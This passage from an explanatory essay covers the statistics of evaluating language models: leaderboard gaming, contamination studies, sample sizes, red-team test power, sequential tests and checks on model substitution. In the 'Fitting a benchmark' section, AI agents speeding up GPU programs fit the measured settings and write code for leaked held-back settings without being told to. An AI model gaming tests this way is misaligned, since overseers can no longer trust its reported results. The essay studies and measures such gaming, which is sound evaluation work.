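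The real results show the same contrast. Gordienko and colleagues had results for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, and for 22 models on 57 MMLU subjects. The table gives the number of tasks or subjects that the median model needs to reach the top.

| Way of combining scores | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) | MMLU (57 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13 | 16 |
| Median score | 12 | 23 |
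| Pairwise majority (beating each rival on at least half the tasks) | 12 | 29 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |

The median model among 4,507 is far from first place, and models closer to the top need less training to reach it. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1% of the models, or 44, could reach first place by training on five or fewer tasks under a plain average, compared with about 22 under the mean win rate. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could do so under a plain average. Only one could under the mean win rate, and it must be the current leader, which needs no training.

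The assumption of perfect scores favours the developer. In practice, training on leaked questions may raise a score only partly and may damage other abilities, so the real numbers are probably higher. A model's mean win rate also depends on which rivals are on the list. Partly because of this drawback, the organisers of HELM, the collection that supplied the MMLU results, used average scores instead for a new leaderboard in 2025.

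Gordienko and colleagues argue that cheating takes more effort and is easier to detect when it requires training on more tasks. This protection is limited when all the tasks are public, since a developer willing to train on 13 of them has little reason not to train on more. Their calculation measures how vulnerable a leaderboard is, not how often anyone has exploited it.

### Fitting a benchmark without being told to

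All of this can happen without a developer intending it. In the experiment reported in *Gaming Without an Attacker* (August 2026), three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) tried to speed up programs for a graphics chip. In each round, a model proposed a new version, and the system kept it only if it ran faster on a few measured settings. After 10 to 15 rounds, the system tested the final program on a setting it had held back. The task descriptions asked for programs that worked for any setting, and nobody told the models to game the test.

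Across 22 tasks, 53 runs ended with a program at least 5% faster than the original on the measured settings. In 16 of those runs (30%), the gain did not carry over to the held-back setting. One program ran 8.1 times as fast as the original on the measured settings but 10% slower on the held-back setting, where two programs gave wrong results.

The 30% figure needs two corrections. In two of the 16 cases, the program was not at fault, because the original already ran at the hardware's limit on the held-back setting and could not be improved. Four more programs passed the final test only because the task descriptions had accidentally revealed the held-back settings and the models had written code for them. That makes 18 of 53 programs fitted to the benchmark, or about a third. When the experimenter, Víctor Gallego, removed the hints and repeated those tasks, the four specialised solutions disappeared,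 and one 2.3-fold speed-up on the held-back setting became a slowdown.

Gallego ran each combination of model and task once, on a single type of chip, so the proportion is uncertain. When three of the runs were later repeated, one gave the same harmless result, one produced a program fitted to the benchmark in a different way, and one did not reproduce the original improvement.

A developer who keeps whichever version of a language model scores best applies the same kind of selection. But these tasks were measured on only about three settings each, and the programs could read which setting they were running on. A benchmark with a thousand prompts is much harder to fit through selection alone. The experiment shows that a benchmark can be fitted without dishonest intent, but its rate of one in three does not apply to published comparisons of language models.

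### A test that found no significant sign of gaming

The main evidence on the other side comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. If developers tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise, or report only flattering ones, models should look better on those benchmarks than on others. The researchers compared two groups of benchmarks from 2024 or later: nine on which at least one of eight leading developers had reported a result, and ten on which none had. They used each group separately to estimate each model's general ability, on a scale where the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year.

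Models looked better on the advertised benchmarks, but only by 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress. To test whether chance could explain this gap, the researchers split the benchmarks into two groups at random many times. They repeated the analysis with different benchmarks fixing the scale and got p-values between 0.10 and 0.37, with an average of 0.22. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the grouping makes no difference, and none was below the 5% significance level.

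Their figures allow a rough estimate of the test's power. If the gaps from random groupings follow a bell curve, a p-value of 0.22 for a gap of 0.12 units implies a standard error of 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test was two-sided or one-sided. The test would then detect a true gap of 0.12 units only about one time in five. It would detect a gap four times in five only if the gap were about 0.3 to 0.4 units, or roughly six to eight months of progress. The ten best models in the data were all within about 0.2 units of one another, so gaming could have reordered all of them without producing a significant result.

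The method also cannot detect gaming that every developer does equally. It estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, so equal tuning by all developers would make the benchmark look easier.

Other choices make an effect harder to find. The researchers classed a benchmark as one the developers had optimised for if any of the eight had published even one result on it, whether or not anyone had tuned a model to it. They also focused on models not heavily optimised for one benchmark, which leaves out some of the models most likely to show an effect. When a model had several scores from different test set-ups, they kept the highest, so some selection may already be present in both groups.

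The result still counts against the more extreme claims, because an average advantage of much more than 0.4 units on advertised benchmarks would probably have been detected, unless all developers shared it. The study does not support the idea that benchmark scores are mostly an artefact of gaming. Its result is consistent with no gaming, but also with enough gaming to determine which of several close competitors ranks first.

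### Rebuilt test sets

A more direct check is to build a new test set the same way as the old one and run the same models on both. If all the models' scores drop by about the same amount, the new questions may just be harder, and the ranking still holds. If some models' scores drop much more than others, those models probably benefited from the old questions.

The best-known example comes from image recognition. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar, 2019) tested models on new images, collected by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the old test images, but the models' ranking barely changed. Improvements on the old images came with even larger improvements on the new ones, the opposite of what tuning to the old test would produce. The researchers concluded that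 the new images were slightly harder.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later supported this conclusion. It traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the replicators had matched the new images to the old, leaving only 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, made an even cleaner comparison. They reconstructed 50,000 handwritten digits that belonged to the original test set of the MNIST benchmark but had never been distributed. After 25 years of experiments on the public digits, error rates were slightly off, but the order of the models was still broadly reliable. They credit pairing, meaning that researchers had always compared models on the same digits.

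Unlike these image models, which learned from a separate training set, a language model may have trained on the test questions. For GSM1k, published in 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write about 1,200 new arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular public benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size, though many of the strongest models showed hardly any drop. Models more likely to reproduce the old problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had partly memorised them. Here the drop differed between models, so the old benchmark could rank two models in the wrong order.

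In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) rebuilt one category of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and called the result a retro-holdout. They took particular care to show that the new questions were as hard as the old ones. Each of three models trained before TruthfulQA existed did about equally well on both versions. People who saw two old questions and one new one picked out the new one 31% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. A language model trained to tell the two versions apart was right 54% of the time, not significantly better than chance.

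Some of the 20 newer models tested scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. If these gaps are accurate, comparing GPT-3.5 with Mistral 7B on the public questions favours GPT-3.5 by 4.6 points.

The check on difficulty has two weaknesses. The margin of error for two of the three older models was 7 to 8 points, so the check could have missed a noticeable increase in difficulty. The older models were also much weaker than the ones under test, and two sets of questions that are equally hard for a weak model may differ in difficulty for a strong one.

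Haimes and colleagues take the gaps as proof that developers game evaluations, but public questions can also enter training data by accident. An earlier study measured how often three of the models could fill in missing text from TruthfulQA word for word, a sign of memorisation. Mistral 7B did so most often, at 15%, and GPT-3.5 least often, at 10%, even though GPT-3.5 had the larger gap. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these figures do not show that memorisation explains the inflated scores.

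## How many prompts it takes to detect a difference

Several of the checks on published scores used too few questions or benchmarks and could easily have missed the effects they tested for. Before running a comparison, a tester can calculate how many prompts it needs from the smallest difference worth detecting, the desired chance of detecting it, the false positive rate, and how much scores vary from prompt to prompt.

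### The sample-size formula

A two-sided test looks for a lead by either model. At a 5% false positive rate, it reports a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The observed gap varies around the true gap, δ. For it to pass the cut-off 80% of the time, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off, which makes 2.80 in all. The standard error is √(V/n), where n is the number of prompts and V is the variance of the difference on one prompt. Setting δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

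n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ² ≈ 7.85 · V / δ².

If each model answers a separate sample of prompts, V is the sum of the two models' variances. For models with true rates of 73% and 70%, V is 0.73 × 0.27 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.4071, and each model needs about 3,550 prompts. If both models answer the same prompts, V is d − δ², as in the earlier paired comparison. If 15% of the prompts are discordant, about 1,300 prompts are enough.

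The table gives the number of prompts for other gaps, when the weaker model's true rate is 70%.

| True gap (points) | Separate samples, prompts per model | Same prompts, 15% discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 290 | 110 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 460 |
| 3 | 3,550 | 1,300 |
| 1.5 | 14,430 | 5,220 |
| 1 | 32,640 | 11,770 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed, because the formula divides by δ². The figures in the last rows of the paired column may be too high, since very similar models often disagree on fewer prompts. If the models disagree on only 5% of prompts, detecting a one-point gap takes about 3,900. Raising the power to 90% adds about a third to any figure in the table, and lowering the false positive rate to 1% adds about half.

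The formula can also give the smallest gap that a given number of prompts can reliably detect. With 1,000 prompts, that gap is about 5.6 points if each model answers a separate sample of prompts, or 3.4 points if both answer the same ones. The three-point lead in the earlier example was significant in the paired comparison, but a paired test of that size would detect a true three-point gap only about 69% of the time.

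Low power also distorts significant results. With separate samples of 1,000 prompts, a measured lead has to exceed about 4 points to be statistically significant. If the better model is really 3 points ahead, every significant result in its favour exaggerates its lead.

Tests with too little statistical power were common before today's language models. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined published improvements on standard language-processing tasks and predicted that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. Most of the papers did not report a significance test.

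In a paired comparison, only the discordant prompts, those on which the two outcomes differ, provide evidence of a difference. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing fairness, calculates that 20 discordant pairs give 80% power only if at least 80% of them favour the same side. With about 30 discordant pairs, a 75% split is enough. The protocol originally used 30 pairs of prompts to test whether a model refuses one group's requests more often than another's, but raised this to 50 after the calculation showed that 30 would reveal only flagrant bias. It reports any category with fewer than 25 pairs as "insufficient sample", without a significance test.

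### Why repeated answers cannot replace more prompts

Asking each prompt several times removes some of the luck in the answers. In Miller's formula for this case, each model answers every prompt K times, and V becomes

V = ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²) / K.

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances due to chance in the two models' answers, and ω² measures how much the gap between the models' average scores varies from prompt to prompt.

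Suppose the models' average scores on individual prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. Then ω² is 1/12, and the variance due to luck is 1/6 for each model. Detecting a three-point gap takes about 3,630 prompts if each model answers each prompt once, 1,020 if it answers ten times, and about 730 even with unlimited repetition. Ten answers per prompt bring the total from the two models to about 20,000 answers instead of 7,000, so repetition makes sense mainly when new prompts are hard to get.

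When the number of prompts is fixed, collecting more answers to each one can still help a lot. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites another of Miller's examples, in which this reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

Problems arise when testers count repeated answers as if they came from new prompts. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran 36 programming tasks 13 times each, which gave 468 pairs of results per model. To correct for repetition, statisticians divide the number of results by the design effect,

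1 + (m − 1)·ρ,

where m is the number of results per task and ρ is the correlation between results on the same task. Here the design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, so the 468 pairs were worth between about 38 and 195 independent ones. The study could reliably detect differences in correctness of 3 points for some models, but only 21 points for others.

### Rare failures

A tester who wants to know whether a model ever does something harmful needs a different calculation. If the model fails on a share f of all prompts, the probability that n fresh random prompts include at least one failure is

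1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a model fails on 1% of prompts, a tester needs 299 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts, and 0.01% takes 29,956. A tester who sees no failures in n prompts can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. After 2,100 prompts without a failure, for example, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 700.

Comparing two low failure rates takes many more prompts than finding one failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how likely eight well-known test suites were to detect that a new model had halved a harm rate of 1%. The power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, had 22.6%. The expected counts of harmful answers are too small to show the difference reliably. On 250 prompts, for example,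 a tester would expect 2.5 harmful answers from the old model and 1.25 from the new one.

Reaching 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model in a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, or 4,670 in a two-sided test. The sample-size formula above gives the same figures. Half of the suites had adequate power for a more common kind of harm, with a rate of 8%.

Kaur assumed these harm rates and took only the prompt count from each suite. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts, for instance, are harmless requests that a model should not refuse. The percentages therefore describe what tests of these sizes could detect, not how good each suite is.

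### When a clean result is strong evidence

Kaur also argues that a test too small to compare two models may be large enough to show that one of them is fairly safe. Suppose a regulator is unsure whether a model's harm rate is p or half of that. If n independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n.

For p = 1% and 520 prompts, the factor is 0.073, so the odds of the higher rate fall to about one fourteenth of what they were. For p = 0.1%, the factor is 0.77, so the regulator learns little.

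The table gives the number of prompts Kaur calculates for different standards of evidence, assuming that none of them produces a harmful answer.

| Standard of evidence | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the higher rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model with rate p has less than a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
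| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The right standard depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the standard in the last row.

For a suite of a given size, this gives a harm rate above which a clean result is strong evidence. If strong evidence means a tenfold change in the odds, that rate is about 0.9% for 520 prompts and 0.2% for 2,100. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most anyone could realistically run. Even then, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the harm rate in question is below about 0.0014%. For harms that rare, regulators need other kinds of evidence rather than a larger benchmark.

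Kaur claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. With 520 prompts, this holds for rates above about 0.13%, and at 1% the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. But at 1%, a single harmful answer also favors the safer model, because even that model would produce 2.6 on average. The 1.4 figure therefore compares two reassuring results and doesn't show that a clean test outweighs evidence of danger.

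These figures hold only if the prompts are independent. Many safety prompts are variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. If each template has 25 variations and the correlation within a template is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 150 independent ones. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an old Anthropic model, which reported harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. Testers sampled five answers to each prompt, but the card didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Readers could estimate how many prompts led to at least one harmful answer, but not how often a user would get one.

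Skilled testers can sometimes learn more from a few attempts. In Kaur's illustration, a search for harmful behaviour succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A search that finds no harmful behaviour is as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts with no harmful response, at a harm rate of 0.1%. The whole search counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes, because each prompt depends on earlier answers. Testers must first try the search on a model known to be unsafe to learn the 90% figure, and Kaur says that almost no laboratory reports such a rate.

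### Results that are "not significant"

A small test can help a provider that wants to show that an update did no harm, because it can miss a real drop. *Reasoning-Aware Compression* (2026) compared language models with compressed versions, which store each weight in fewer bits and cost less to run. One compressed model scored 6.25 points lower than the original on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, a drop the paper marks as not significant. The comparison used five experiments of 30 samples each. Even if these were 150 different problems per version, an unpaired test would reliably detect only drops of about 14 points or more from a score of 80%. The paper attributes the lack of significant differences in accuracy to limited statistical power.

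*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of drift in the memories that language models store, reports that one change to the system moved the drift measure by 0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.014 to 0.033. With 172 cases, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.033 or larger. Detecting an effect of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many cases, so the result was compatible both with no effect and with a real effect too small for the study to detect.

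An older comparison of two leading models had a similar problem. A 2024 paper reported that OpenAI's o1 was better than existing models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reanalysed its results for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two public test sets, using counts estimated from a figure in the 2024 paper.

| Test | Prompts | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | p-value |
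|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmless requests (XSTest) | 250 | 232 | 222 | 0.12 |
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 313 | 274 | 247 | 0.004 |

o1's lead on harmless requests was not significant, so these two tests were not enough to show that it was better at both. If the true rates were 92.8% and 88.8%, as observed, an unpaired test with 250 prompts per model would detect the gap only about a third of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 820 prompts per model.

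Beyer and colleagues treated the two models' answers as separate samples, although both models answered the same prompts. A paired test might have given a different result. o1's ten-prompt lead would be significant under McNemar's exact test if the models disagreed on no more than 20 of the 250 prompts. The published totals don't show how often they disagreed.

The significant result came from refusals scored by an automated judge that appears to have been biased against Claude. When people checked the refusals, the rates were 92% and 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). A larger sample would not have corrected the judge's bias. Beyer and colleagues add that the original paper's overall findings remain sound because OpenAI also tested the models on larger internal datasets.

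### Testing for equivalence

To show that two models are about equally good, a tester first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, and the tester needs enough evidence to reject it. With a margin of 2 points and a 5% false positive rate, the tester can conclude that the models are equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2. A small sample gives a wide interval, which makes equivalence harder to establish.

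If the models are in fact equally accurate, the number of shared prompts needed for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² · d / m² ≈ 8.56 · d / m²,

where d is the share of discordant prompts and m is the margin. For d = 15% and a margin of 2 points, this gives about 3,200 prompts. A margin of 1 point takes four times as many. If the true difference is not exactly zero, the number rises, and it grows without limit as the difference approaches the margin.

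*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applies this kind of test to claims that compression does not harm a model. In the main example, versions of the same model compressed with two common methods, GPTQ and AWQ, scored 74.28% and 73.70% on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The two versions were discordant on 17.66% of the problems, meaning one was right and the other wrong. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems.

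That figure is too low for the stated power of 80%. Singh's formula uses 0.84 where the one above uses 1.28, so it accounts for the estimate falling outside the limits in only one direction. When the models are truly equal, the estimate can fall outside in either direction, and 2,730 problems give a power of only about 60%. Reaching 80% takes about 3,780 problems.

The number of prompts needed depends on how often two models disagree, not on how hard the questions are. GPQA is harder than MMLU, but compressed models disagreed with their originals on only about 5% of GPQA questions, compared with 14% of MMLU questions. Showing that two models are equivalent within a margin of 2 points, at 80% power, takes about 1,040 questions like GPQA's or 3,000 like MMLU's.

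Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Among the 309 newer ones, 17.2% had enough evidence to show equivalence within 2 points and 6.1% showed a significant difference. Most of the rest showed neither. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different questions right.

Singh also examined 16 public claims that compression had done little or no harm to a model. None had stated an equivalence margin in advance. Their main weakness was that readers could not check them, because none came with the question-by-question results needed to do so. Eleven gave enough information to judge the size of the test. Singh calculated that ten of these tests were large enough for a margin of 2 points, though the higher requirement for 80% power might change some of those verdicts.

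Smaller tests can miss much larger losses. In a side study, Singh compared compressed versions of a small model with the original on 400 MMLU and 200 GSM8K questions. They disagreed on 20% and 29% of the questions, respectively. At those rates, a paired test would reliably detect a loss only if it were about 6 points or more on MMLU, or 10 or more on GSM8K.

Both compression methods adjust the compressed model using a sample of text, and Singh repeated each with five different samples. In five of eight comparisons, the better method depended on which sample was used. More test questions could therefore show which of two compressed models was better, but not which method would do better with another sample of text.

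*Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (2026) tested whether Borealis 2, a model developed from Gemma 4, gave outdated legal figures more or less often than the original. Of 411 questions, 10 got an outdated answer only from Borealis and 11 only from Gemma. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to +2.5 percentage points, well inside the study's limit of 10 points either way. This is good evidence against a large difference, but anyone who cares about a difference of 2 points would need a larger test.

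### Deciding the plan in advance

If testers choose the margin or the number of prompts after seeing the results, they can make almost any outcome look favourable. Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, sample size, margin and method of analysis beforehand. Readers can then compare the report with the plan.

In Singh's audit, the number of claims found to rest on too small a test depended on the choice of margin. The registered plan set a margin of 2 points but allowed "the claim's own margin when it states one". In the first analysis, the count was one of 12 claims. Singh then treated the largest difference each source reported as its margin, and the count rose to five. Excluding one claim reduced it to four, the figure Singh published. Ten days later, Singh decided that a reported difference was not a stated margin and returned to 2 points, which brought the count back to one,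 now out of 11. Preregistration did not prevent the mistake, but the dated record let readers see it.

A preregistered test can still have too few samples to reach its own significance threshold. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a study of language models that tidy up code recovered from compiled programs, preregistered a rule requiring a p-value below 0.05 from five pairs of results. The smallest p-value its test can give with five pairs is 0.0625, so no result could have met the rule.

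The same study shows why testers should not stop as soon as a result looks good. One effect was +0.054 (p = 0.021) with 12 items but −0.005 (p = 0.65) with 25. A second effect was significant with 12 items but not with 20. If the researchers had stopped at 12, they could have reported both effects as significant.

Repeated checks raise the chance of a false positive. Suppose two models are equally good, and a tester applies an ordinary 5% test after every 100 prompts, up to 1,000, and stops at the first significant result. The false positive rate is then about 19%. With 100 evenly spaced checks it is about 37%, and a tester who keeps adding prompts and checking without limit will eventually get a false positive.

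### Sequential tests as bets

A sequential test lets the tester check the results after every prompt without this problem. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the gambler cannot make money on average. Large growth in the gambler's wealth is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

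To test whether model A is better than model B, the gambler can bet a fraction λ of the current wealth on A at each discordant prompt. The bet multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ if A got the prompt right and by 1 − λ if B did. If the models are equally good, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected wealth stays at 1.

Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often the gambler can get lucky. If Wₜ is the wealth after t bets and the null hypothesis is true, then

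P(Wₜ ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. If a gambler starting with 1 could reach 20 more than 5% of the time, stopping there would give an average final wealth above 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible when every bet is fair. The inequality covers all times at once, so the tester can check the wealth after every prompt and stop when it reaches 20.

Suppose the gambler always bets 20% of the current wealth on A. In the earlier example, A won 90 of the discordant prompts and B won 60, so the final wealth is

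1.2^90 × 0.8^60 ≈ 20.5,

which is just enough to conclude that A is better. If either model might be better, the gambler can put half of the initial wealth into bets on each. The final wealth is then only about 10, and the tester needs more prompts. An ordinary two-sided McNemar's test already finds this result significant, but only if the tester had decided on 1,000 prompts in advance.

The sequential test saves prompts when luck or a large gap makes the difference obvious early. If A's true lead is 3 points and 15% of prompts are discordant, the one-sided version will eventually detect the lead, after about 1,000 prompts on average. An ordinary one-sided test needs about the same number for an 80% chance of detecting it. But some runs of the sequential test need far more prompts than average, so a tester with a limited budget may have to stop without an answer.

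The size of the bet affects the test's power but not its false positive rate. In this example, 20% is the best choice. A gambler who bet 40% each time would slowly lose money even though A is better. Since testers don't know the true rates beforehand, practical methods use earlier results to adjust each bet. This is allowed as long as the gambler places the bet before seeing the next answer.

The same idea gives a confidence sequence, a range that the tester can update after every answer. The tester keeps a separate account betting against each possible value of the model's accuracy and drops a value when its account reaches 20. With probability at least 95%, the true accuracy never leaves the range. Hsu and Shekhar use this method so that a tester can stop once the range is narrow enough. The coverage of an ordinary confidence interval is not guaranteed when the tester stops this way.

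### Detecting a change in behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use betting to check whether a model has changed. Their test sends each prompt to the original model and the current one, and a scoring program rates both answers from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. If b and b′ are the two scores, wealth is multiplied by

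(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).

Here φ is a small neural network, trained on earlier answers to tell the two models' scores apart, and ε is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. If ε = 0 and the behaviour has not changed, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the bet is fair. The auditor reports a change when the wealth reaches 1/α.

The researchers took three open models with seven to eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They removed the models' safety training in steps and saved ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 samples and α = 5%, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer samples for versions that had changed more. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false positive rate stayed below 5%. These trials had only 24 repetitions, and even no false positives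 in 24 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 12%, so the mathematical guarantee is better evidence of a low false positive rate than the experiment.

A tolerance above zero lets an auditor ignore small changes. In a translation test, the researchers set the tolerance to the difference that adding a few examples to the prompt made to Llama's translations. They compared Llama with Aya-23-8B, a much better translator, and detected the difference in nearly all 32 runs after only 100 samples. The tolerance can be hard to choose because the auditor has to estimate distances between models. In two settings of another experiment, 3 of 24 tests reported a change that was supposedly within the tolerance. Even with a correctly set tolerance, at least three false positives would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

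Richter and colleagues note that their test can miss a change that appears only on very unusual prompts. The test gains no evidence from a change that the prompts never reveal, so detecting rare failures still takes many prompts. The test also needs a reliable way to score the behaviour, and none yet exists for some important behaviours, such as deception.

### Leaderboards that anyone can check at any time

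Repeated checks are a bigger problem for leaderboards, because organisers update them often and readers compare many models. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking one model above another only when a betting test supports it. Pairs without enough evidence stay unranked. The probability of making any false claim, across all pairs and all updates, is at most the chosen α.

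They ran ten models on GSM8K 20 times. The ranking from a single run differed from the overall ranking in 9 of the 20 runs, always because three closely matched models changed places. After two complete runs, their method could rank 41 of the 45 pairs of models. The guarantee requires independent runs, which cannot be verified from the scores alone because a service might reuse stored answers. It also covers only the problems on the list, because every run uses the same ones.

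Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, study models on a stream of new questions. Their method finds the top few models without ranking the rest. For 15 models there are 3,003 possible top fives, and the method uses a separate account to bet against each one. It eliminates a group when the account against that group reaches 1/α, and it returns the last group left. It can return a wrong group only if the account against the right one reaches 1/α, and the probability of this is at most α, however many other groups there are.

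On six benchmarks, Kuang and Xia's method found the top five models with 41.3% to 46.5% fewer questions on average than RankCS, an earlier sequential method. Their version that skips models whose position is already clear needed 35.5% to 38.4% fewer answers in total than a version of RankCS that stops testing such models. The method assumes that the questions are independent random draws.

### Why these methods do not repair a provider's choice of prompts

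Neither a large sample nor a valid stopping rule helps if the provider chose the prompts. Ville's inequality requires every bet to be fair when the null hypothesis is true. If a provider knows which prompts its model will win, it can choose prompts that make the gambler win every bet. A gambler who stakes 20% of their wealth on each prompt would then pass a wealth of 20 after 17 prompts, even if the two models are equally good overall. A provider can also run several tests privately and publish only a favorable result. With ten independent sequential tests at α = 5%, the chance of at least one false positive can be as high as 40%.

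Safety tests have the same limitation. Kaur shows that a clean result on prompts from one distribution sets no upper limit on the harm rate on prompts from another, unless something is known about how the two are related. The harmful behaviour could occur almost entirely on prompts that are very rare in the test but common in use.

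## Whether answers alone can show which model a service runs

A test result describes the model that answered the prompts. Customers who use a model over the internet see only its answers, so they cannot check directly that the service still runs the tested model. Model substitution means serving a different or altered model under the advertised model's name. The substitute may be a smaller model or a quantised (compressed) copy of the advertised one.

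*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of the services failed an identity check. One service sold as GPT-5 gave answers that matched those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. A failed check does not prove fraud, because a service may switch models to cope with heavy demand or alter one by mistake.

### Why benchmark scores miss a substitution

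An obvious check is to run a benchmark through the service and compare the score with the published one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this with five open models and their 8-bit versions. The two largest models scored almost the same as their 8-bit versions.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, original | 78.2% | 88.4% | 35.6% | 29.6% |
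| Llama 3 70B, 8-bit | 77.8% | 87.5% | 35.6% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2 72B, original | 82.2% | 86.8% | 37.4% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2 72B, 8-bit | 82.0% | 86.9% | 37.7% | 31.1% |

On GPQA Diamond, both 8-bit versions scored higher than the originals. Some smaller models lost more. Llama 3 8B, for example, fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on MATH.

The sample-size formula implies that an auditor has little chance with the large models. The gap on MMLU for Llama 3 70B is 0.33 points. If the two versions disagree on 14% of the questions, as the compressed models in Singh's study did, detecting that gap 80% of the time takes about 100,000 shared prompts, roughly seven times as many as MMLU contains. Cruder substitutions are much easier to catch. Llama 3 8B scores 62.8% on MMLU, and fewer than 140 prompts per model would usually distinguish it from the 70B version.

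Even a clear drop in the score can have an innocent explanation. Cai and colleagues point out that a service may run the right model at a higher temperature than the auditor assumes, and not every service discloses this setting.

They also tried other checks that need only the text of the answers. Classifiers trained on 10,000 answers to tell an original model from its quantised version were right about half the time, no better than guessing, although the same kind of classifier can tell unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy. Models asked about themselves usually named their family, but gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. Comparing answers word for word was too strict. With the randomness switched off, answers from several commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy in 100 queries, probably because of small differences in hardware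 and software.

### Comparing whole distributions of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the full text of the answers instead of scores. The auditor chooses a set of prompts and collects several answers to each from both the service and a trusted copy of the advertised model. The null hypothesis is that both sources have the same distribution of answers to these prompts.

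To measure how far apart the two sources are, the auditor needs a rule for how similar two answers are, which statisticians call a kernel. The Hamming kernel compares two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token, meaning the same word or piece of a word. The distance between the sources, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is then

MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2·E[k(y, z)],

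where k is the kernel, y and y′ are two answers from the trusted copy, and z and z′ are two answers from the service. Suppose two answers from the same source agree on 12 of 50 tokens on average, whichever source it is, but answers from different sources agree on only 11. The squared distance is then 12 + 12 − 22 = 2. If both sources run the same model, it should be zero, apart from chance.

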